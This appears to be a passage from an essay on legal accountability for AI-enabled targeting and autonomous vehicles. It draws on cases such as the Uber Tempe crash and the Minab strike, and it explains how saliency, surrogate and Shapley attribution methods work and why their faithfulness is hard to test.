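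Courts could blame hardly anyone if blame always required a true account of how a decision came about, which is a good reason to think it doesn't. Investigators reached useful conclusions about Kunduz without examining anyone's brain activity, partly because they knew what people had said to each other.

The comparison has limits, though. An inquiry can question the person who gave that reply, compare the answers with the aircrew's, and ask which description of the building each of them had. Lying to the inquiry would be a further wrong, and a court can punish the person if they were reckless. None of this is possible with a munition. Engineers can rerun its network as often as they like, which nobody can do with a soldier's brain, but they will get scores and no testimony about what anyone knew. The inquiry must therefore look elsewhere for a person who may be at fault, whereas a soldier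 who made an equally opaque decision could be that person.

Kovite hopes that AI able to explain itself will eventually be more transparent than people, and so easier to correct, but says this depends on DARPA's research succeeding. Kovite also quotes a warning from that research that a simplified description of a complex system misleads users who cannot understand its limitations.

### What a handler knows

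Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that people who use a weapon may need to predict it more than they need to explain it, and uses dogs as an example. A good handler cannot see into a combat assault dog's mind, but still knows when the dog will behave, when it may not, and when it will misbehave in a predictable way. Wood's pet dog sniffs in six distinguishable ways, one of which means that food is close by and the dog must go on the lead immediately. A stranger would see only a dog sniffing, and Wood doubts that a written guide to the six sniffs would help much.

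Wood thinks it reasonable to hold handlers responsible for their dogs' mistakes, while admitting a gap in the law on animals in combat. By analogy, someone who has trained thoroughly with an opaque weapon can be responsible for deploying it badly. Explanations matter less to that person than to the engineers who design the weapon and repair it after an error. Wood adds that explanations have no value while a weapon flies unsupervised, because nobody is there to read them.

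In the incident behind the Koohi litigation, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing the 290 people on board. Wood cites this as a failure that explanations would not have prevented, and attributes it to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface, and bad cooperation between units. The system was probably opaque to its crew in practice, but it could have been explained in principle.

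The dog analogy applies only if an army does a good deal to familiarize its soldiers with the weapon. A handler spends a long time with one animal, but a loitering munition may be unpacked on the same morning it destroys itself. Copies with the same weights behave alike, so soldiers could gain some familiarity from simulators or recordings of earlier flights. If the army never gave them that chance, they were not handlers in Wood's sense, and whoever sent them out with the weapon may be more at fault than they are.

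Wood's argument also leaves some room for explanations in an inquiry, because an accident investigator has much in common with the troubleshooters whom Wood expects explanations to help. But an engineer repairing the munition is looking for a change that stops it from scoring trailers as guns, while an inquiry into fault must determine whether somebody should have made that change earlier.

### Errors that people and machines share

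Bo rejects the assumption that there is a single machine decision to explain before anyone can be blamed. She was replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who had argued that accountability gaps are nothing new. A soldier who honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank commits no war crime, so in Heller's view autonomous weapons should worry us only if they widen the existing gap. Bo answers that nobody can cleanly separate the machine's errors from the human ones. People label the training pictures, decide what counts as a target, and approve what the system proposes, while the system influences which targets they consider and how long they spend on each.

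Bo, following the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, describes some human mistakes as forced errors, which conditions elsewhere in the system make inevitable. Bo cites a source who told +972 Magazine that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a target by Lavender, an Israeli system, mainly to check that the target was male. If an analyst approved the tractor at that pace, an inquiry that stopped at the analyst would miss whoever set the pace. Bo expects criminal law to turn increasingly to omissions, such as failures of supervision.

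Bo recognises that spreading responsibility over a whole system has a drawback. In an account by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan that Bo quotes, the targeting specialist feels that the commander forced an unrealistic estimate of casualties, and the commander believes that the information was good. Everyone can blame a flaw in the file, and a neural network gives them one more thing to blame. Since prosecutors must prove their case against each person separately, state responsibility or compensation may suit shared errors better than prosecution.

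An inquiry that cannot look inside the network may also blame whoever was nearest to it, simply because that person's actions are easy to describe. Bo describes a similar pattern in studies of aviation, where control moved to automated systems but blame for accidents stayed with the pilot.

Bo concedes that a causation test may be impossible with some AI methods. That could defeat a charge that leaving out trailers caused the strike, because someone has to connect the missing pictures with the 0.91. Retraining the network with trailers and running the same frame again would be evidence of a connection even if nobody could read the weights. But if the developer has discarded the training data, the charge might fail for lack of proof. A charge that the commander ignored a written warning about farmland would survive, because the decision to launch links the ignored warning to the strike.

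### The Uber crash in Tempe

Without a prosecution over AI-enabled targeting to examine, the closest evidence comes from roads. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data, its video and a playback of what its sensors had recorded. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software labelled Herzberg and where it predicted she would go:

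| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
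| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Uber's software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. That alone did not have to be fatal, because any object crossing the road is a hazard. But Uber's engineers had designed the software to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Each time the software relabelled Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It also had no provision for people who crossed away from a crosswalk.

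The car had plenty of room to stop. It was travelling at 44 miles an hour when the radar first detected Herzberg, about 107 metres away. Uber had limited the automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car would have stopped in about 41 metres, covering 25 while the braking built up and 16 at the full rate.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car within its limits. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms, and gave Vasquez no alert during that second. Volvo's own emergency braking was off, as it always was when Uber's system was driving.

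The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators they occasionally met people crossing between junctions. Uber trained its operators for such encounters. These facts would help prove foreseeability in a negligence claim, and all of them come from interviews and company records.

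The NTSB did not explain what in the sensor data made the software label Herzberg a "vehicle" one moment and "other" the next. Its *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical document behind the findings, connects the failure to label her a pedestrian with the absence of a crosswalk. The final report instead states that the software could identify pedestrians but did not predict that they would cross there, and that identifying objects is difficult for any such system. The findings about Uber did not depend on explaining the changing labels, because a careful company would have expected labelling errors and planned for them.

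Uber reran the recorded data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that a safer design was feasible, although Uber ran the simulation itself and had changed several things at once. The result cannot show which change would have saved her, or whether Uber could have made that change before the crash in March.

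The NTSB determines probable cause but does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in civil actions for damages. According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, while prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The court heard that she had been streaming a television programme. The legal result resembles the aviation cases that worry Bo, in that criminal blame fell on the person nearest the controls. Uber's own conduct stayed out of court, and the NTSB's wider findings show that the unexplained labels were not the reason.

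The investigators could find the rule that discarded her tracking history because Uber's software worked in separate stages and recorded a label and a predicted path at each moment. If a single network had turned sensor data directly into steering and braking, there might have been no such rule to find. Investigators of a weapon might not have separate stages or records like these to examine.

### Cruise and Tesla

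On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired to review the crash, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed the taxi to move out of traffic after a side impact, but in this crash it should have stayed where it was.

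Exponent also found that a side camera had captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The published findings describe this failure but do not trace it to particular training pictures or weights. They still identify a design choice that people could examine: what the taxi should do after a collision when it may have misjudged what it hit. The clearest official finding of wrongdoing concerned a false report rather than the taxi's perception. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

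In Benavides v. Tesla, which a federal court in Miami tried in 2025, a jury divided fault for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance software on, when he reached down for a dropped phone. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

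The claimants argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and exaggerated what the system could do. The jury found a defective design and a failure to warn. Tesla said that McGee alone was to blame, in part because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. It asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict and said it would appeal.

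The claimants' experts had recovered data from the car's computer showing what its cameras had detected before the crash. The claims concerned where Tesla allowed the software to run and what the company told drivers, so the jurors did not have to decide why Autopilot's learned components processed the scene as they did. The jurors did not have to give reasons for their verdict, so nobody can tell from it how much each argument contributed to the 33 per cent.

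### The Minab school strike

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, from November 2026, describes how Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

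Each explanation requires different evidence. If the intelligence was out of date, investigators would want to know when somebody last checked the site's entry and whose job it was to update it. If people ignored warnings, there should be messages showing who sent the warnings and who received them. "Over-reliance on AI" is vaguer. It could mean that a model misidentified the school as a military target, or that software passed along an old entry and hurried reviewers trusted it. In the second case, there may be no learned misclassification to explain.

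Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Even if Palantir is right, the people who supplied the data or reviewed the target could still be at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time of the strike. In June, Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*.

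It is unsettled whether any learned model helped to select the school. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Until it does, the public cannot check how old the intelligence was, what Maven displayed about the site, or how long anyone examined it before approving the strike.

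## What saliency maps, surrogate models and other explanations compute

An inquiry into the tractor strike might have more evidence than the public has about Minab. If the munition transmitted its last frame and the developer kept the weights, an engineer can rerun the network and apply a post-hoc explanation method to the score of 0.91. Most of these methods produce attributions, which are numbers that assign parts of the score to parts of the image. Software usually overlays these numbers on the image as a saliency map, or heatmap, with the brightest colours where the numbers are highest.

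Each method for producing a heatmap calculates something more specific than what the network "looked at". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The analyst always has to choose something, such as a blank image to compare the frame with, and choosing differently means asking a different question.

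### Gradients

One of the oldest methods, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to image classifiers, measures sensitivity. Imagine making a single pixel very slightly brighter. The gradient is the rate at which the raw score for "self-propelled gun" changes in response, and software can compute it for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. For a colour frame, the map shows at each pixel

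M = the largest of |∂S/∂red|, |∂S/∂green| and |∂S/∂blue|

where S is the raw score and the three colours are the pixel's values. A large M marks a pixel that needs only a small change to move the score a lot. That is not the same as a pixel that produced the score. The formula also drops the sign, so a bright spot on the drawbar could mean that brightening the drawbar would raise the gun score, or that it would lower it.

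*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how sensitivity can mislead, using a network with one input, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map gives no importance to the network's only input. Similarly, a drawbar might appear dark on the map if it had already raised the gun score as far as it could. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added (the formula is in Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*). The resulting map looks less speckled, but it still describes only small changes around the frame.

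Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids the flat spot by starting somewhere else. The analyst picks a baseline image x′ and moves in a straight line from it to the real image x, collecting gradients on the way:

attribution of pixel i = (x_i − x′_i) × the average of ∂F/∂x_i along the line

In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and 0 along the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the software takes between 20 and 300 steps along the line and checks that the sum approximately equals this difference.

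Integrated Gradients divides the difference between the frame's score and a baseline's score among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and scores near zero, such as a black image. The munition's class list has no entry for "none of these", so a black image may not score near zero. If it scored 0.10 as a gun, the method would distribute the remaining 0.81 of the frame's 0.91.

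A positive attribution is also easy to misread as evidence that increasing the feature would raise the score. Suppose the gun score rises from 0 to 1 as the drawbar brightens, then falls to 0.6 in the glare of the low sun. Measured from a black baseline, the drawbar's attribution is +0.6, yet brightening it further would lower the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference fails in general for methods such as Integrated Gradients.

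### Class activation maps

Many image networks are convolutional, which means that they slide small filters across the picture. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, and each has high values where some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build a heatmap from this layer instead of from the pixels. Their method first computes the gradient of the raw gun score with respect to every cell of every feature map. It averages the gradients over each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero:

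weight a_k = the average over cells of ∂S/∂A_k

heatmap = max(0, a_1A_1 + a_2A_2 + … + a_KA_K)

where A_k is the k-th feature map. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. The heatmap shows where the patterns occur that, at this layer, push the gun score up. Anything that counted against "gun", such as the tractor's cab, comes out blank, because the formula discards negative totals.

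The grid is small, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. If such a grid were stretched over the munition's frame of 640 by 640 pixels, each cell would cover a square about 46 pixels wide, which might well include both the drawbar and the mud beneath it. Unlike the values from Integrated Gradients, the grid's values do not normally add up to a score.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's maps partly by drawing a box around the largest bright patch and comparing it with boxes that people had drawn around the object. The error rate was 56.5 per cent, against 61.1 per cent for the older gradient maps. But this test measures how well a map locates the object, and the network might have used something else. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, their method highlighted a butterfly and also part of the leaf it was on. If the munition's network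 had learned that guns stand on mud, an accurate map would be bright on the mud and would do badly on a test like this.

### Covering parts of the picture

It is also possible to do without gradients and simply hide something. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of an image and watched how the classifier's output changed. The attribution of a patch P is

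f(x) − f(x with P covered)

To see how this works on the tractor, divide the frame into two regions, the object (tractor and trailer) and the background. An engineer blacks out one region, then the other, then both, and gets these invented scores for "self-propelled gun":

- neither region visible: 0.10
- object only: 0.35
- background only: 0.45
- both visible: 0.91

Covering the object lowers the score by 0.46, and covering the background lowers it by 0.56. These drops add up to 1.02, which is more than the whole score, because each region adds more to the score when the other is visible, and both drops include that joint effect.

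Covering one patch at a time can miss such joint effects altogether when two patches can stand in for each other, because hiding either one then changes little. RISE, a method by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, hides many patches at once. It generates thousands of random masks, runs the network on each masked frame, and gives each pixel the average score of the frames in which that pixel was visible:

importance of pixel p ≈ (1 / (N × q)) × the sum over masks of f(x masked by M_i) × M_i(p)

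Here N is the number of masks, q is the chance that a pixel is visible, and M_i(p) is 1 if mask i leaves pixel p visible and 0 if it doesn't. With two regions, each visible half the time, the object gets 0.63, the average of 0.35 and 0.91, and the background gets 0.68, the average of 0.45 and 0.91. These are average scores, not shares of the 0.91, so even a pixel with no effect would get a substantial value, and only the differences between pixels are informative.

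Neither method requires access to the network's weights, so an investigator who could send pictures to the network and read the scores could use both, even if the developer refused to hand over anything else.

### LIME, a local surrogate

A surrogate model is a simple formula that imitates the network. LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, fits one around a single image. It splits the frame into regions, makes many copies with some regions hidden, runs the network on them, and then looks for a short weighted sum g whose predictions come close to the network's scores. It chooses the g that minimises

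the sum over copies z of closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

so copies that resemble the original frame count for more. The analyst reads the coefficients of g as the attributions.

In the two-region case there are only four possible frames. Say that LIME gives the full frame a weight of 1, frames with one region hidden a weight of 0.5, and the fully blacked-out frame a weight of 0.1, with no penalty for complexity. The best fit is then

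g = −0.04 + 0.418 × (object visible) + 0.518 ×

The surrogate g predicts 0.896 for the full frame, close to the real 0.91. For the blacked-out frame it predicts −0.04, which is impossible for a softmax score. That is acceptable for a formula meant to hold only near the original image, but the coefficients describe g, not the network. They also depend on which frames the analyst counts as close to the original. Weighting all four frames equally would change the coefficients to 0.355 and 0.455 without any change to the network.

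### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a team among its members. For an image, the members are regions. Reveal the regions one at a time in a random order, note how much the score rises when each one appears, and average over all possible orders. In symbols, with d regions and v(S) for the score when only the set S is visible,

attribution of region i = the sum over sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

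Two regions can appear in only two orders. If the object appears first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.35, a gain of 0.25. If it appears second, it raises the score from 0.45 to 0.91, a gain of 0.46, so its average gain is 0.355. The background gains 0.35 when it comes first and 0.56 when it comes second, which averages 0.455. The two averages add up to 0.81, the difference between the scores for the full frame and the blacked-out one.

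Twenty regions have 2^20 combinations, a little over a million, so analysts usually run only a sample. KernelSHAP, part of the SHAP family of methods by Lundberg and Lee, fits the same kind of weighted sum as LIME, but it weights the combinations so that, if it used all of them, its coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values.

The usual argument for Shapley values is that no other way of dividing the score among regions meets a short list of fairness conditions. For instance, a region that never changes the score must get nothing, and two interchangeable regions must get equal shares. But the proof assumes a fixed v, the function that gives the score when some regions are hidden, and somebody has to decide what "hidden" means before v can be defined.

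Suppose a second engineer thinks black rectangles are unnatural and hides regions by blurring them heavily. The fully blurred frame scores 0.30, the sharp object on a blurred background 0.70, and the sharp background with a blurred object 0.40. The untouched frame still scores 0.91. The object now gains 0.40 when it appears first and 0.51 when it appears second, an average of 0.455. The background gains 0.10 and 0.21, an average of 0.155. All the methods that hide regions are affected:

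| Method | Object (black) | Background (black) | Object (blurred) | Background (blurred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.460 | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.210 |
| RISE | 0.630 | 0.680 | 0.805 | 0.655 |
| LIME, weighted as above | 0.418 | 0.518 | 0.488 | 0.188 |
| Shapley values | 0.355 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.155 |

Every method ranks the background first with black rectangles and the object first with blurring. A claimant could use the first result to argue that the network had learned a shortcut from the mud, and the developer could use the second to reply that the network had relied on the vehicle itself and misidentified it. The network and the frame are the same in both cases, and neither engineer has made an error. Agreement among the four methods would be poor evidence, since they agree only because they share a baseline.

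This problem is known and does not depend on the invented numbers. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls the choice of baseline somewhat arbitrary and warns that it heavily influences the result. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compare several ways to set up the calculation and find that they give very different answers, which in their view makes the uniqueness proof meaningless. Some versions even credit features that the model never uses. Integrated Gradients also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show that, for a model that multiplies two inputs, each input gets half the credit if the baseline is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it if the baseline is (1, 0).

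The analyst must also decide which output to explain. The gun's raw score was 4.0 and its share was 0.91. If the tractor's raw score had been 0.4 instead of 1.4, the gun's share would have risen to 0.95 with no change in its raw score. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found that the most important feature can depend on whether one explains a probability, its log-odds or a yes/no decision.

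The munition made a yes/no decision at a threshold of 0.85. The same calculation can be run on that decision by replacing each of the four scores with 1 if it meets the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Only the full frame meets it, whether regions are hidden with black rectangles or blurring. The object and the background therefore get one half each, because hiding either would have prevented the dive. This is arguably the more relevant calculation for an inquiry into the strike.

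### Counterfactuals, concepts and training images

A counterfactual explanation is an altered image instead of a set of attributions. The method searches for the image x′ that

minimises distance(x, x′) while keeping f(x′) below 0.85

A counterfactual search might return the same tractor without its drawbar, scoring 0.79. A reader with no mathematics can understand that, but the result depends on how the method measures distance. If distance means the total change in pixel values, the nearest image is likely to be the original frame with speckle too faint to see, which is useless to an inquiry. Developers therefore add constraints to keep the image realistic. One method that Sarpong and Commey describe fills the hidden parts of the image with material from a generative model, so the result also depends on what that second model tends to generate. There may also be several good counterfactuals.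 The same tractor at noon might score below 0.85 too, and the search cannot establish whether the drawbar or the sun accounts for the original score.

Concept activation tries to connect the network with words such as "barrel". In its best-known form, TCAV, an analyst collects pictures that contain barrels and random pictures that don't, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations (the intermediate numbers) at one layer. A simple classifier then finds the direction v that best separates the two sets. For any image,

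sensitivity to "barrel" = (gradient of the gun score with respect to the activations) · v

A positive value means that shifting the activations slightly towards "barrel" would raise the gun score. TCAV reports the fraction of gun pictures with a positive value, so 150 out of 200 gives 0.75. This fraction describes how the network treats guns in general, though an analyst could also compute the sensitivity for the tractor frame. The method can test only concepts that somebody thought of, so an analyst who never collected pictures of drawbars or mud would get no result about them.

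All these methods relate the score to the frame or to what the network makes of it. Another kind relates it to the training pictures. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, a 2024 study from Sandia National Laboratories, call it instance-based explanation. The standard calculation, the influence function, estimates what would happen to the penalty on the tractor frame if the developer had left out one training picture z:

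change in penalty ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(frame)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training pictures, L is the penalty for a single picture, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights, and H is a matrix describing how the average penalty curves as the weights change. The engineer labels the frame "tractor" and sorts the training pictures by this number, starting with the most negative. Removing the pictures at the top of the list would reduce the mistake most. If the first fifty all show guns on churned mud, an investigator has a lead on how the shortcut arose and can ask who chose those pictures.

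For a large network, the formula only roughly approximates retraining, and it requires the training data, which the developer may have discarded. It also ranks only pictures in the training set, so it cannot identify missing ones. The most plausible complaint against this developer is that the training set contained no pictures of trailers.

### From classifiers to object detectors

Researchers designed most of these methods for classifiers, which give one set of scores for a whole image. The munition's network is a detector, which draws boxes around the objects it detects. Hiding part of the frame can move a box, split it in two or make it disappear, so an analyst has to define what counts as "the same detection" before measuring how it changed.

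D-RISE, the detector version of RISE, handles this with a similarity score. After each random mask, it finds the new detection most like the original and multiplies three numbers: how much the two boxes overlap, how alike their class scores are, and how confident the detector is that the new box contains an object. The product replaces the class score in the RISE average. If a mask shifts the box sideways by half its width, with nothing else changed, the area the two boxes share is a third of the area they cover together, and the weight falls by two thirds. A bright patch on a D-RISE map may therefore mark something that helped the network locate the tractor rather than something that led it to label the tractor a gun. ODAM, a gradient method that *PIEDet* (2026) also describes, produces visualisations related to class and to location for each detection, which is more useful if the dispute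 is about the label.

There are now many such tools. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) reviews explanation methods for deep object detectors. It cites SODEx, which applies LIME to the detector YOLOv4, and G-CAME, a relative of Grad-CAM. *EIVE* (2026) covers detection transformers, a newer design, and gives a separate visual explanation for each detected object.

*PIEDet* objects to post-hoc methods in general because they work separately from the detector, which makes it hard to guarantee that the map reflects the detector's actual reasoning. Such maps also generally fail to show what concept a highlighted region represents. If a map highlights a drawbar, the detector may have represented it as "long thin metal thing", "gun barrel" or "shadow at this angle". *PIEDet* instead proposes detectors with built-in explanations based on prototypes. These could help future inquiries, but they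 cannot be added to a munition that has already exploded.

### Tools built for radar target recognition

Several research groups have adapted these methods to military target recognition, mostly with synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes and works through cloud and dust. The images are grainy and the vehicles in them are small. Each vehicle casts a radar shadow, a dark area behind it that returns no echo. The groups' criteria for success are at least as informative as their saliency maps.

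*C-RISE* (2023) modifies RISE for a network trained on MSTAR, a public set of radar images, here of ten types of vehicle. The network recognised 97.6 per cent of the targets. The method enlarges 2,000 random grids of 8 by 8 cells into masks, then uses the masks to blur parts of the image instead of blacking them out. It sorts the masks into four clusters by the network's outputs, combines the masks in each cluster, and weights the clusters by how strongly they support the predicted class. Blurring is meant to avoid disturbing the structure of the image, but it also changes the baseline, as the second engineer did in the tractor example.

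The main test measured the share of the heatmap's total brightness that fell inside a box drawn around the vehicle. The average was 50.6 per cent for *C-RISE*, 37.3 per cent for RISE and 49.8 per cent for the best of the other methods. The difference from RISE varied widely by vehicle. For the BTR-60, an armoured personnel carrier, the share rose from 10 per cent to 47 per cent, but for the D7, a bulldozer, it fell from 64 to 44. As with Grad-CAM, the test assumes that the network should be using the vehicle. *C-RISE* also reports tests that do check the network's response, by deleting or inserting the pixels that the map ranks highest. It did clearly better than RISE on insertion but worse on deletion.

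Self-Matching CAM, a class activation method for radar, multiplies each feature map by the radar image itself. The heatmap then follows the vehicle's outline closely, which its developers regarded as a strength. In their tests, hiding the highlighted region lowered the network's confidence. Keeping only that region lowered it much less than with other class activation methods, but the network still could not classify images reduced to that region. Pixels that are dark in the radar image stay dark after the multiplication, so some of the outline comes from the image and would appear regardless of what the network had learned.

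In *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images*, Oveis, Giusti and colleagues (2023) turned LIME's output into a number that an operator can read beside the class score. They used it to examine how much recognition depended on the target and how much on irrelevant background. They also used it to choose which old examples to keep when training the network on new vehicle types, and judged the results by whether recognition improved. A map can help improve recognition without being good evidence about any single image.

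Some researchers have tried to explain predictions in terms of physical structures instead of pixels. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) describes a method that converts a network's features into scattering components, which correspond to physical structures that reflect radar, and expresses each prediction as a weighted sum of them. These components are closer than a heatmap to the terms an expert witness would use. The paper reports good recognition and interpretability on four benchmark datasets.

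In the Sandia study, Bauer and colleagues applied nine attribution methods to six networks trained on simulated radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The networks recognised between 87 and 94 per cent of real images. The study analysed 400 images with four kinds of measure: whether the highlighted pixels affected the score, whether the map stayed stable under small changes, how concise it was, and whether it changed with the class being explained. The rankings of the methods varied with the measure and the network, and the study found no clear best one.

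Bauer and colleagues also disagree with how *C-RISE* and others score explanation methods. They argue that a map may be valid even if it defies an expert's expectations, so the share of its brightness that falls on the vehicle should be used to describe the network, not to grade the method. By this measure, the largest network seemed to rely mainly on the vehicle, while one of the small networks seemed to distinguish the vehicle from its shadow much less clearly.

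Even that finding needs caution, as the study notes, because many of the methods used a black baseline. A radar shadow is already black, so covering it with black changes nothing. In Integrated Gradients, the factor (x_i − x′_i) is then zero, so the shadow gets no credit however much the network depends on it. Bauer and colleagues suggest three other methods for studying shadows, but one of them multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, which has the same flaw, at least if the software stores black as zero. The same problem could arise in the tractor case with an ordinary camera. If a dark shadow under the trailer had made the drawbar look like a barrel, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would leave the shadow out of the explanation.

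### Reasons, intentions and unreasonable designs

The formulas in this section use only the network, the frame, and sometimes a baseline, some example pictures or the training set. They do not include the contract that specified farmland, the $200,000 that pictures of trailers would have cost, or the written warning to the army. None of these methods can output a judgement that the design was unreasonable, because that requires comparing the design with an alternative that somebody could have chosen and what it would have cost.

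They also do not output a reason in the sense in which a soldier gives a reason for firing. The 0.455 for the background measures how scores change when an engineer hides parts of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic the network uses. An investigator who writes that the munition attacked "because of the mud" has added an interpretation, which may be right but needs its own evidence.

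Nothing in the attributions corresponds to intention either, so they don't show that the network "ignored" the trailer or "decided" that the drawbar was a barrel. Those verbs come naturally, but in a report on a death they can sound like findings about a culprit.

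## Whether explanations are faithful to the network

Suppose the engineer's heatmap of the tractor frame is brightest on the drawbar. The drawbar may have contributed little to the score of 0.91, even though most people would find the heatmap convincing because a drawbar looks a bit like a gun barrel. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it looks reasonable to a person, and faithful if it matches what the network computed. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, warn that in legal settings an unfaithful explanation can suggest principled reasoning while hiding biased or arbitrary patterns.

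A faithful map can also look absurd, for example by highlighting churned mud, so comparing maps with expert opinion is a poor test of faithfulness. *Position* (2026) recounts a study of chest X-rays in which seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists. The comparison cannot show whether the maps misdescribed the networks or accurately described networks that relied on the wrong parts of the image.

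Nobody has a list of the network's true reasons to compare a map with, so researchers have had to devise indirect tests.

### Deleting what the map ranks highest

In a deletion test, an engineer blacks out the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records the score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. In an invented run on the tractor frame, the engineer deletes a quarter of the image at each step. The score starts at 0.91 and falls to 0.50, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.10 with one map's ranking, and to 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 with a second map's. The area under the curve is about 0.33 for the first map and 0.56 for the second, so the first map does better.

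An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. Deletion and insertion are still the usual tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single measure of faithfulness, and notes that the results can be sensitive to the settings.

One of those settings is the baseline, which replaces the deleted pixels. The engineer who used black rectangles ranked the background first, and the one who used blurring ranked the object first. A deletion test would not settle their dispute, because its result depends on the baseline. With black rectangles, hiding the background first lowers the score to 0.35 and hiding the object first lowers it only to 0.45, which supports the first engineer's map. With blurring, hiding the background first lowers the score only to 0.70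 and hiding the object first lowers it to 0.40, which supports the second engineer's map. Each engineer could honestly give the inquiry a faithfulness test that favours their own map.

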